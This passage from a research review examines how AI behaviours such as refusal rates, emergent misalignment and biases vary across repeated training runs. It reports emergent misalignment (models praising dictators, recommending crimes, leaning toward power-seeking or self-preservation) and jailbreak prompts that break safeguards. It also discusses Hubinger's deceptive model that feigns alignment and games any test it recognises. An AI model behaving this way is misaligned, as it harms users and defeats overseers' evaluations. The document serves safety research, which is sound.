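The pattern is specific enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and looked for the most similar pattern among the models with the other post-training seed. The closest match came from the same pretraining run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. They identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar pretraining run in 24 of 50 cases.

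Much of the 0.811 correlation is trivial. Some prompts are refused by nearly every model and others by hardly any, so any two models' refusal patterns will agree to a degree. On 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could subtract the effect of features that recur from prompt to prompt. The correlation gap then grew from 0.210 to 0.525 between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only the data.

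Chang and colleagues also averaged the results over groups of 5 to 24 related prompts. When one model's refusal rates for two groups differed by 10 to 20 percentage points, a model with a new post-training seed reversed the order of the groups only 2.2% of the time, but a model from another pretraining run on the same data reversed it 25.3% of the time. A developer who tests one run can therefore get a fair idea of the next run's overall refusal rate and still be misled about a particular topic.

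Fine-tuning can be the more important stage. According to Chang and colleagues, earlier work on BERT found that a new fine-tuning seed added more disagreement on task predictions than a new pretraining seed. One possible reason is that fine-tuning BERT for a task usually adds a classifier with random starting weights, whereas the post-training seed here changed only the order of the examples.

### One seed, different models

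A new pretraining seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, and either might determine the pattern. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the 1B base models twice more from its original seed, with the same code and data and bit-for-bit identical starting weights. The two reruns differed from each other only through hardware noise, but both also differed from the original run in hardware type and software versions.

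They then post-trained all three base models with four seeds each. The average correlation between models from different runs of this one pretraining seed was 0.844, with an interval of 0.835 to 0.853. The correlation was 0.814 between pretraining runs with different seeds on the same data, and 0.985 between models that shared a single pretraining run. Compared with using different seeds, repeating the seed therefore raised the correlation by less than a fifth as much as sharing a run did. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, but the correlation between them, 0.851, was not detectably higher than the 0.839 between the first rerun and the original.

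Chang and colleagues also trained two base models that each took the starting weights from one released run and the data order from another. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the starting weights, 0.822 between models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither.

So rounding errors alone can give a model a substantially different refusal pattern. Jordan found a similar effect in image classifiers, where multiplying one starting weight by 1.001 caused almost as much disagreement as changing the seed. A developer therefore can't recreate a model from its recipe and seed, and would have to keep the weights. However, the evidence comes from reruns of a single base model, and the intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for differences between base models.

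### Does the pattern settle down in larger models?

If the refusal pattern self-averaged, the correlation between pretraining runs would approach 1 as models grew. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment at two smaller model sizes, again with three pretraining runs at each size.

| Parameters | Same pretraining run | Different runs on the same data | Difference (95% interval) |
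|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 (0.189–0.218) |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 (0.198–0.224) |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 (0.160–0.183) |

The difference is smallest for the 1B models, and its interval lies below the other two intervals. But these intervals again account only for the choice of prompts. Three runs give three pairs of base models, and at 1B the correlations for those pairs ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. Another three runs could easily shift the average by as much as the apparent improvement. The split of variance in the overall rate comes only from the 1B models, so it doesn't show whether that spread shrinks with size.

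The models are also small by current standards and all belong to one family, with the same architecture and nearly the same post-training. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with data from other public sources, the gap barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178.

The automatic judge is a more serious weakness because it missed many refusals. The average refusal rate was 47% by its labels, but an audit of them raised this to 72%. If the judge made the same mistakes on similar responses, it could also exaggerate how alike two models from the same pretraining run are. To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. The gap in correlation, this time uncorrected for sampling noise, was 0.156 by their labels and 0.203 by the judge's. The interval for the gap by human labels runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so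 these labels confirm that there is a gap but don't measure its size precisely.

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Developers train models to refuse, but some dispositions appear without anyone intending them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave disturbing answers, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes, to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

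Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The difference comes from the choice of questions, so one can compare rates from two runs only if both used the same questions.

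Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, using two seeds. For each seed they fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies completed 240 sentences, three times each, and a judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The sentences covered eight areas, including deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The size of the effect is how much lower the insecure copy scored. Five models showed a statistically significant effect on at least one seed, marked here with an asterisk:

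| Model | First seed | Second seed | Larger effect divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) | 3.06* | 4.42* | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671 billion) | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* | 2.9 |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent only in the first two models, because the other three reached significance on only one seed. This is a poor test of whether the seeds differ. For example, an effect of 1.02 in Qwen3-235B was significant, but one of 0.99 in Llama was not. The effects were positive on both seeds in all five models, though they differed in size by a factor of 1.2 to 2.9.

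The second seed also gave the larger effect in all five models. This may be chance, because if the seed's influence were unrelated from one model to the next, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five one time in 16. The same pattern would also appear if each seed put the training examples in the same order for every model and one order were more harmful than the other.

Larger models tended to show stronger emergent misalignment, and Schreiber and Goldstein found it on both seeds only in models above 200 billion parameters. This doesn't mean that larger models vary less between seeds, since DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest difference, 1.36 points. The effect was significant on both seeds because it was so large on average.

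Emergent misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code, and its timing could depend on the seed. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 of 40 for one seed and at step 12 for the other. A developer who stopped both runs at step 24 would have found only one misaligned. Rangriz's phase-retrieval students had a similar random delay, and their apparent outcome also depended on when training stopped.

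One can also try to steer a run toward a different outcome instead of repeating it with new seeds. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules, some of which raised the rate repeatedly during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest advantage they found was small and kept shrinking as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that it was mostly sampling noise.

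In this experiment, training loss largely predicted how misaligned the model would be. By contrast, the scores of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models on familiar data barely predicted how the models would handle the misleading sentence pairs. However, Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule on a single fine-tuning task, and a search over seeds might have found something that varying the schedule didn't.

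Weak effects are harder to compare between runs. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the insecure code and on its educational version, and collected 400 answers from each model. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code 4.5–8.0%, so the contrast that Betley and colleagues found was absent or reversed. With 400 answers at such low rates, sampling alone gives each figure a standard error of about one percentage point, so the ranges can't show how much the true rates differed.

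Nadaf's main experiment produced a much higher rate, averaging 27.7% over three seeds. The interval of 21.3% to 34.6% reflects uncertainty from the choice of prompts and does not measure how much the three runs differed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses one seed for each fine-tuning configuration in its benchmark and states that its intervals leave out variation between training seeds.

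### Where a misaligned model misbehaves

More is known about which prompts bring out emergent misalignment than about how its rate varies. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that, for 12 models, the model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning can be used to predict which prompts will lead to misaligned answers. These answers concentrate on prompts that the original model represents similarly to the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's internal activity as it read each prompt to predict the alignment score after fine-tuning, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variance between prompts.

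Runs that fine-tune the same model share this starting point, so they should misbehave on similar prompts, even if at different rates. A new pretraining run could cause the misalignment to appear on different prompts, even with the same fine-tuning data, if it changes the model's internal representations as much as it changed the refusal patterns in Chang's experiment. These studies don't test this because they all fine-tuned existing models.

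Small details of the data can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once and protect the model against its return. This apparent effect depended largely on differences in response length. With the lengths evened out, further training could make the model misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. Nadaf notes that the length difference was in the safe answers generated for those experiments, not in the datasets of the earlier studies. Still, repeated runs with new seeds hold every such detail fixed, so two research groups that believe they are following the same recipe could see larger differences than either would find by changing the seed.

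### Biases and other side effects

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer toward it. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to one designed to trigger the bias. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each.

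The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did. Some biases were stable, but others were near zero on one seed and much stronger on another. Averaging over the three seeds recovered a recognizable pattern. Across the 32 biases, the averages correlated with the scores of the publicly released versions of the same models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. In more than two-thirds of cases, either most seeds had the same direction of bias as the released model, or the difference was too small to be significant.

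Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the fine-tuning data between the two models. The results grouped mainly by base model rather than by fine-tuning data, so the researchers concluded that the biases come mostly from pretraining. But they didn't repeat any pretraining run, and OLMo and T5 differ in both pretraining data and architecture, so the grouping could be an effect of either of these or of chance. The distinction matters because Chang and colleagues found that two base models trained on the same data can also leave different marks on the models built from them. They also mention earlier studies in which measures of bias changed when only the pretraining seed did.

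Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter Korean answers with fewer lists, then tested it on 8,139 ambiguous questions about people from different social groups. The correct answer to each question is that one can't tell. As a side effect of the fine-tuning, the share of questions with a stereotyped answer rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points on three seeds, so the largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest. Many of the questions share a template, and once Han allowed for this, only the first increase was clearly different from zero. Testing the same model again changed the share by 0.013 points, so variation between tests doesn't explain the spread.

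Nearly all of the increase came from the model's answering more often, rather than from a greater tendency to pick the stereotype when it did answer. Han therefore compared the answer rate under four recipes with the same prompts and settings but different target responses, again with three seeds each:

| Target responses in training | Change in answer rate over three runs (points) | Standard deviation |
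|---|---|---|
| Original long responses | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | 0.12 |
| The same responses, cut short | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | 0.44 |
| Rewritten in the short style | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | 0.46 |
| Short, but keeping doubts and questions | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | 2.12 |

If each question varied independently between runs, the standard deviation could be at most about 0.44 points, and it would probably be well below that because most answers should stay the same from run to run. The first three rows are near or below this limit, so they don't establish a shared cause. The last row is almost five times the limit, so something in that recipe must have shifted the answers to many questions together, in opposite directions on different seeds. Han couldn't identify which feature of the target responses was responsible. All four recipes used the same base model and amount of data, so the content of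 the training data can change how much chance affects the result, as well as the average result.

Results also varied between runs in the Greek fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. Two runs scored 76.2% and 76.4% on a set of reasoning questions, while the third scored 68.7%, mainly because it scored 36% on logic, compared with about 55% in the others. The drop was in accuracy and answer format, not in alignment. In one comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labeled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. It labeled them "unknown" instead, and its results on the other two kinds of statement didn't change.

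In both the Greek and the Korean models, chance seems to have affected how readily a model commits to an answer. This single threshold influences thousands of responses, so a change in it can shift many of them together. It also resembles the decision whether to refuse.

The experimenters say the Greek collapse happens in roughly one run out of three, but with only three runs, the true frequency could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Still, the control runs led them to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down, because each rested on a difference smaller than the 7.7-point gap between seeds.

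### What keeps its sign, and what keeps its size

Whether a side effect has the same sign in every run depends on its relative variance R_X. If the effect is normally distributed over runs, the probability that the next run has the opposite sign to the average is 0.1% when R_X is 0.1, 16% when it is 1, and 31% when it is 4. R_X must be much smaller for the effect to also stay roughly the same size from run to run.

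Few of these dispositions keep both. The Greek models always reasoned in Greek, and Han's models always answered less often after training on the original long responses, with an estimated R_X of about 0.006. Emergent misalignment in Qwen3-235B comes close, but was tested on only two seeds. The overall refusal rate of the 1B models also keeps both, with an R_X within a data recipe of about 0.005 by the judge's labels, or a typical deviation of 7%.

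Emergent misalignment in the other four affected models had the same sign across runs but varied in size, and so did the increase in stereotyped answers. This is weak evidence that the sign is stable, because if a recipe had no effect on average, three runs would still all agree in sign one time in four, and two runs would agree half the time. Han's comparison between recipes is somewhat stronger evidence, since the model answered more often in all three runs with the short style than in any of the three with the long responses. Complete separation between the two groups would still happen by chance one time in ten.

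In models trained to be brief but still express doubt, the change in answer rate varied in both sign and size from run to run, as did some individual cognitive biases. Small differences between recipes are also inconsistent across runs. A developer can estimate a 1B model's refusal rate to within a few points from one run, but comparing one model from each of two data recipes gives the wrong answer about which recipe leads to more refusals almost a quarter of the time.

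## What measurements would settle the question

Researchers were debating what experiments on dispositions would find before anyone had run most of them. Most of these experiments have used two or three runs per recipe at a single model size, which is not enough to show whether the differences between runs shrink as models grow.

### Rival expectations

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) considers a model that behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later. In training, it acts just like a model that shares its developers' goals, so which of the two they get depends on which solutions gradient descent tends to find. Hubinger thinks researchers understand this tendency too poorly to settle on one account of it, so he works through the argument under two.

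If path dependence is high, runs of the same training recipe can produce very different models, and the order of events during training matters. If a model's goals come to match the intended ones before it learns that it is being trained, deception would not improve its performance, so gradient descent would not move it toward deception. If the model learns about its training before then, deception could improve its performance. If path dependence is low, the order doesn't matter, because similar training procedures all reach essentially the simplest solution that fits the data.

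Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. The BERT models of McCoy and colleagues suggest high path dependence, as does reinforcement learning, where the same setup may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Grokking suggests low path dependence. In grokking, a network trained on arithmetic makes little progress on new problems for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm. Hubinger also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as drawing random weights and keeping those that perform well. In 2022 he leaned slightly toward low path dependence but noted that the two cases don't cover every possibility.

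Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, split the idea into separate claims:

- Models trained with different seeds differ.
- Small changes to the training setup change the final model.
- The differences form distinct clusters.
- A run that enters a cluster stays there.
- The model in mid-training predicts the final one.
- Small early interventions have lasting effects.
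- Internal mechanisms learned early survive to the end.
- One can't tell which solution training will reach without following the order in which the network learns.

They suspect that these claims tend to be true or false together, but they offer no proof and are mostly agnostic about which are true.

Experiments have already shown that some of the claims can hold without the others. Jordan's image classifiers made different mistakes after a tiny change to one weight, yet their true error hardly varied. A recipe can also be very sensitive to the developer's choices, such as the order of training goals in Brown and Young's experiments, and still give the same result each time it is run. Only the first claim bears directly on self-averaging.

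Readers of Hebbar and Hubinger's post disagreed too. One would have bet on almost no path dependence in most current architectures, because results replicate so well. Another pointed out that induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern, form at about the same stage of training in models of many sizes. A third argued that some training processes are path-dependent and others aren't, and that low path dependence is much harder to establish because it requires two models to be equivalent on practically all inputs. Later experiments support the third reader's view that the answer depends on the training process, and it also depends on the disposition.

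### A coarse theory or a detailed one

Physics gives some reason to expect agreement. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a mathematical theory of training is emerging and that it mainly describes averages over many weights and examples. The paper reports that many theorists regard practical networks as noisy approximations to infinitely large ones, although nobody has made this belief precise or proved it. If the belief is right and the infinite network behaves in only one way, differences between runs are finite-size noise and should shrink as networks grow. But a very large network can still have two possible outcomes, as the two-cluster classifier does.

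Simon and colleagues are cautious about how much such a theory can explain. Most large-scale statistics of a network follow no known simple law. They compare their theory to physics, the study of a model's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its personality and goals to psychology, which they place farthest from the theory. The success of simple laws for the loss is therefore weak evidence about refusal. They also report that networks trained from different seeds tend to develop similar internal representations, more so in larger networks, though recent work finds that this depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

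Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing alone can't provide assurance, because networks with equal training performance can compute their answers differently. On this view, two runs that score equally on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs should also differ in their internal structure.

Their Bayesian formula also suggests at what number of examples runs should split between rules. In the earlier example, the odds between the simpler rule and the more accurate one were even at about 117,000 examples. If training sampled from the posterior and the loss gap stayed fixed, more than ten runs in eleven would learn the same rule outside the range of about 114,000 to 119,000 examples. If runs split over a much wider range, ordinary training is not behaving like Bayesian sampling with this formula.

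In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) compare post-training to a liquid crystallizing around a seed crystal. They asked two families of models to make random choices, such as picking a digit, using 100 different openings for each request. The base models' preferences depended strongly on the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, all the openings led to nearly the same preferences, which closely matched those the base model had already shown for one of the openings. Later training mostly concentrated probability on the same choices.

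This suggests that fine-tuning selects one of the options already present in the base model. Samanta and colleagues tested only one released series of checkpoints per family, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning the same base model again would select the same option. They did find that a distribution from one family's base model could predict the other family's fine-tuned preferences, which suggests that separate runs would agree, at least on these tasks.

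None of these works gives a full forecast for repeated runs, but each has consequences that an experiment could check:

| If this is right | Spread between runs of one recipe | As models grow | When chance settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High path dependence | Large, possibly in clusters | May persist | Early in training |
| Low path dependence | Small by the end of training | Stays small | Early differences disappear |
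| Large networks approximate one infinite network | Noise around a single value | Shrinks steadily | No clear prediction |
| Internal structure selects the behavior | Large only where two solutions are almost equally favored | Depends on the task | When the structure forms |

### Choosing the disposition before training

The researcher should write down the recipe, the inputs and the scoring rule before looking at any results. A researcher who tests 100 dispositions at the usual 5% level will find about five that seem to vary between runs even if none does. A broad search like that of Ramanauskas and Şimşek is better for suggesting candidates to test later. Chang and colleagues fixed their predictions and the rule for judging each one before running the experiments that tested them, and labeled their other findings exploratory.

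Sometimes a researcher has to choose prompts by looking at the results. Chang and colleagues tested whether the prompts that most often broke one model's safeguards would also break another's. They picked the worst tenth of prompts using half of the first model's responses, then measured that model's compliance on the other half. Using the same responses for both steps would have made the first model look more vulnerable than it was, because some prompts would have made the list by luck. On the chosen prompts, a model from another pretraining run complied about 93% as often as the first model, and a model that differed only in its post-training seed complied 99% as often.

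The experiment needs at least two sets of inputs, one like the training data and one unlike it, because runs that agree on the first may differ on the second. Where possible, the researcher should also record a continuous quantity, such as the probability of a refusal, because pass-or-fail scoring can exaggerate a small difference.

### Separating the sources of variation

To separate variation due to pretraining from variation due to post-training, an experiment needs several pretraining runs per recipe and several post-training runs per base model, with every final model answering the same prompts. Many prompts with one response each give a better estimate of an overall rate than a few prompts with many responses. Measuring the pattern of refusals across prompts requires many responses to each prompt, because even with 20 responses, the estimated refusal rate for a prompt that a model refuses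 half the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

The measured scores contain noise from the choice of prompts and from sampling, which the analysis has to subtract. One simple method is to divide the prompts at random into two halves and score every model on both. Noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, so the covariance between the two scores across runs estimates the true run-to-run variance. Averaging over all possible splits gives Jordan's estimator. Prompts that share a template should stay in the same half, because a model's quirks on one are likely to recur on the others.

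The next step is to split the remaining variance between pretraining and post-training. Suppose a researcher trains ten base models and gives each one three post-training runs. Among models with the same base, the refusal rate has a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 points). The ten averages, one per base model, have a variance of 10.3. Each average contains a third of the post-training variance, or 1.3, so pretraining contributes the other 9 (a standard deviation of 3 points). In this example, repeating only post-training would miss more than two-thirds of the variance.

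If the developer would also collect new data before retraining, some of the pretraining runs should use a fresh sample from the same source, which adds another level to the split.

### How many runs

Even with perfect measurements of each model, a few runs say little about the spread:

| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Chance of missing an outcome that occurs in 10% of runs | Chance of missing one that occurs in 1% |
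|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 4% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 | less than 0.01% | 37% |

If an outcome occurs in 10% of runs, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It takes 46 to have the same chance of seeing it at least twice, which matters because a single odd run is poor evidence of a second cluster. If the outcome occurs in only 1% of runs, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

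The intervals assume that scores are normally distributed over runs, which fails badly when the scores form two clusters. If 90% of runs score 0 and 10% score 100, the true standard deviation is 30 points, but three runs will all have the same score 73% of the time, giving an estimated standard deviation of zero. Researchers should plot every run and test formally for more than one cluster. If a test on ten runs doesn't detect more than one, they should treat the result as inconclusive.

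Comparing two recipes is also expensive. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives the number of runs per recipe needed to detect a difference Δ at the 5% level with 90% probability, where σ is the standard deviation between runs:

n ≈ 2 × (3.24 σ/Δ)²

If σ is 4.4 points, detecting the experiment's largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both were beyond the experimenters' budget. But they estimated σ from only three runs, and the number of runs required depends on σ squared. Over the 95% interval for σ, the number needed to detect the larger effect ranges from 3 to about 400. It would be sensible to train around ten runs to estimate σ before deciding how many more to train.

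### Does the spread shrink with size?

The experiment then has to be repeated at several model sizes. A natural formula to fit is

R_X = c + a/N^γ

where N is the number of weights. The exponent γ measures how fast the relative variance falls, and c is the part that never goes away. The disposition self-averages if c is zero and γ is positive. No finite experiment can prove that c is exactly zero, but it can put an upper limit on it.

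Suppose c is zero and a researcher trains models at four sizes, each four times the last. With ten runs per size, the standard error of γ is about 0.16. If R_X falls in inverse proportion to width at fixed depth, γ is 0.5, and this experiment would detect the decline almost nine times out of ten. With three runs per size, the standard error is about 0.41, and the experiment would usually miss the decline. Estimating c as well requires more runs or a wider range of sizes.

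R_X can also fall simply because the mean rises. If the average refusal rate rises from 10% to 90% as models grow, while the standard deviation stays at 3 percentage points, R_X falls by a factor of 81 even though the runs agree no better than before. The researcher should therefore report the standard deviation as well.

The plan must specify what else grows with the model. Simon and colleagues think a theory of language-model scaling will probably need data and model size to grow together, so an experiment that only widens a network would answer an easier question than the one developers face.

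### Forking a run

Repeated runs show how much the outcome varies, but not when during training chance determines it. To find out, a researcher can save a run partway through, make several copies of its weights and optimizer state, and finish training each copy with new random draws. If the copies end with the same disposition while separate runs differ, the disposition was already determined when the run was saved. If the copies differ as much as separate runs do, it was not yet determined.

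The total variance is again the sum of two parts, the variance between forked checkpoints in the average outcome of their copies and the average variance among copies of the same checkpoint. The settled share is the first part divided by the total. It can rise during training but never fall, because each step starts from the state that the previous steps produced. In the two-cluster task, the settled share is almost 100% before the first example, because the signs of the output weights determine which kind of classifier the run first reaches.

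The models of Chang and colleagues already include one such fork, at the end of pretraining. Among models with the same data recipe, the pretraining run accounted for 32 of the remaining 51 points of variance in the refusal rate. The share settled by the end of pretraining was therefore about 63%, with wide uncertainty. The same comparison for the refusal pattern, using their correlations, gives about 92%. Forks earlier in pretraining would show when the pattern forms.

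How a model refuses may not be completely settled until very late in pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues (2026) in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in the last 1% of their text. After identical post-training, the branches refused differently. Because the branches saw different text, the difference may come from the data rather than chance.

The settled share also limits how much of the final variance any test or internal measurement at the fork can explain. Hebbar and Hubinger point out that high path dependence would make early checks more trustworthy, because properties would tend to persist. Forking directly tests whether they do. If the settled share is 80% halfway through training but the best available probe explains only 20% of the variance, better measurements could still improve predictions, whereas if the settled share is 20%, no probe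 can predict much at that stage.

Researchers can test early interventions in the same way, by adding a few corrective examples to some copies but not others. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that if the clusters are stable, the intervention should either fade almost completely or move the run into the other cluster for good. An average over copies would hide this, so researchers need each copy's result.

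Forks take less compute than full runs. Two extra copies from the halfway point and two more from the 90% point together take 1.2 times the compute of one full run.

### Cost and existing models

Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each taking about 15,000 processor-hours on A100 graphics processors. The total was 150,000 processor-hours, or about six days on a thousand processors. Adding ten runs at each of three smaller sizes, each a quarter the size of the one before and trained on the same amount of text, would raise the total to about 200,000 processor-hours. Doing 29 runs at the largest size would take 435,000. These figures exclude post-training, forks and the compute needed to generate and judge responses.

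Much of the work could begin with existing models. PolyPythias, a collection of repeated Pythia runs, has ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. If c is zero, these runs are enough to estimate γ with a standard error of about 0.19. But models this small barely have some of the dispositions that matter, and their depth and width both change with size.

DataDecide has larger models but only three pretraining runs per data recipe. If every recipe has the same spread, pooling 25 recipes gives a 95% interval for the standard deviation of 0.84 to 1.24 times the estimate, much narrower than three runs alone would give. However, Han's Korean models varied far more under some recipes than under others, so pooling could hide a recipe with an unusually large spread. With three runs at each of the three sizes that Chang and colleagues used, the standard error on γ would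 be about 0.9, too large to distinguish a relative variance that falls as 1/N from one that doesn't fall at all.

One reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's post suggested a Stanford collection of GPT-2 training runs, five at each of two model sizes, with about 600 checkpoints. Two sizes are too few for a scaling study, but the frequent checkpoints make the collection useful for finding when runs diverge.

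No frontier developer appears to have published how much a disposition varies across repeated full training runs of a model it deploys. Academic work on this is recent. Chang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no earlier study that had repeated a whole pretraining run to see whether the same jailbreaks still worked. Developers may have unpublished results, particularly from smaller models.

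A frontier developer is unlikely to train its largest model ten times, but it could train a smaller version ten times. If the amount of data grows in proportion to model size, training cost grows roughly as the square of model size, so ten runs at a tenth of the full size would cost about a tenth as much as the main run. The developer could also repeat the post-training of the full-size base model, which would directly measure how much that stage varies between runs.

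### What a developer could do with the answer

If a disposition varies little between runs of the same recipe, and its spread shrinks as models grow, an audit of one model is good evidence about the next. The strength of that evidence depends on the standard deviation, even when the disposition self-averages. Within the data recipes of Chang and colleagues, refusal rates had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With that spread, the next model's rate will be within 9.4 points of the tested model's rate 95% of the time. That may be good enough for planning but not for a safety limit of 1%.

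If the disposition varies widely between runs at every model size, an audit applies only to the weights it examined. The developer should repeat the audit after every retraining, even one with the same seed, and sharing a recipe with another company would not guarantee the same behavior. If the variation comes from small differences in procedure rather than chance, as Hebbar and Hubinger consider under high path dependence, companies might have to copy each other's methods very closely. Forks could reduce the repeated auditing if they show that the disposition is settled before post-training, because a new post-training run might then need only a short recheck.

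Predicting a large model's behavior from small runs requires both a small spread between runs and an average that changes smoothly with size. Ten runs at each of four sizes would give the standard deviation for a model ten times larger than the biggest only to within a factor of about two, even if the same power law continued to hold. If the runs form two clusters, small models can be used at most to predict how often each outcome occurs. A large model might also learn a rule that none of the small ones could represent, and more runs at small sizes would not reveal it.

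When variation is large, a developer can benefit from training several models and keeping the best. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, but part of that lead is measurement noise. Given Jordan's variance estimates, choosing the best of ten BERT-Large models by test score would raise true accuracy by about 3 points, compared with about 0.01 points for the 64-epoch image classifiers.

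Choosing among runs improves only what the test measures, so picking the BERT model with the best ordinary score would have done little to avoid models that failed on misleading pairs. The deceptive model in Hubinger's argument would be harder to avoid, because it would try to do well on any test it recognized as part of its selection.

Agreement between runs makes a disposition predictable, but the disposition may still be bad. When nearly every run makes the same mistake, as BERT did on passive sentences, retraining with a new seed won't help, and the developer has to change the training recipe.
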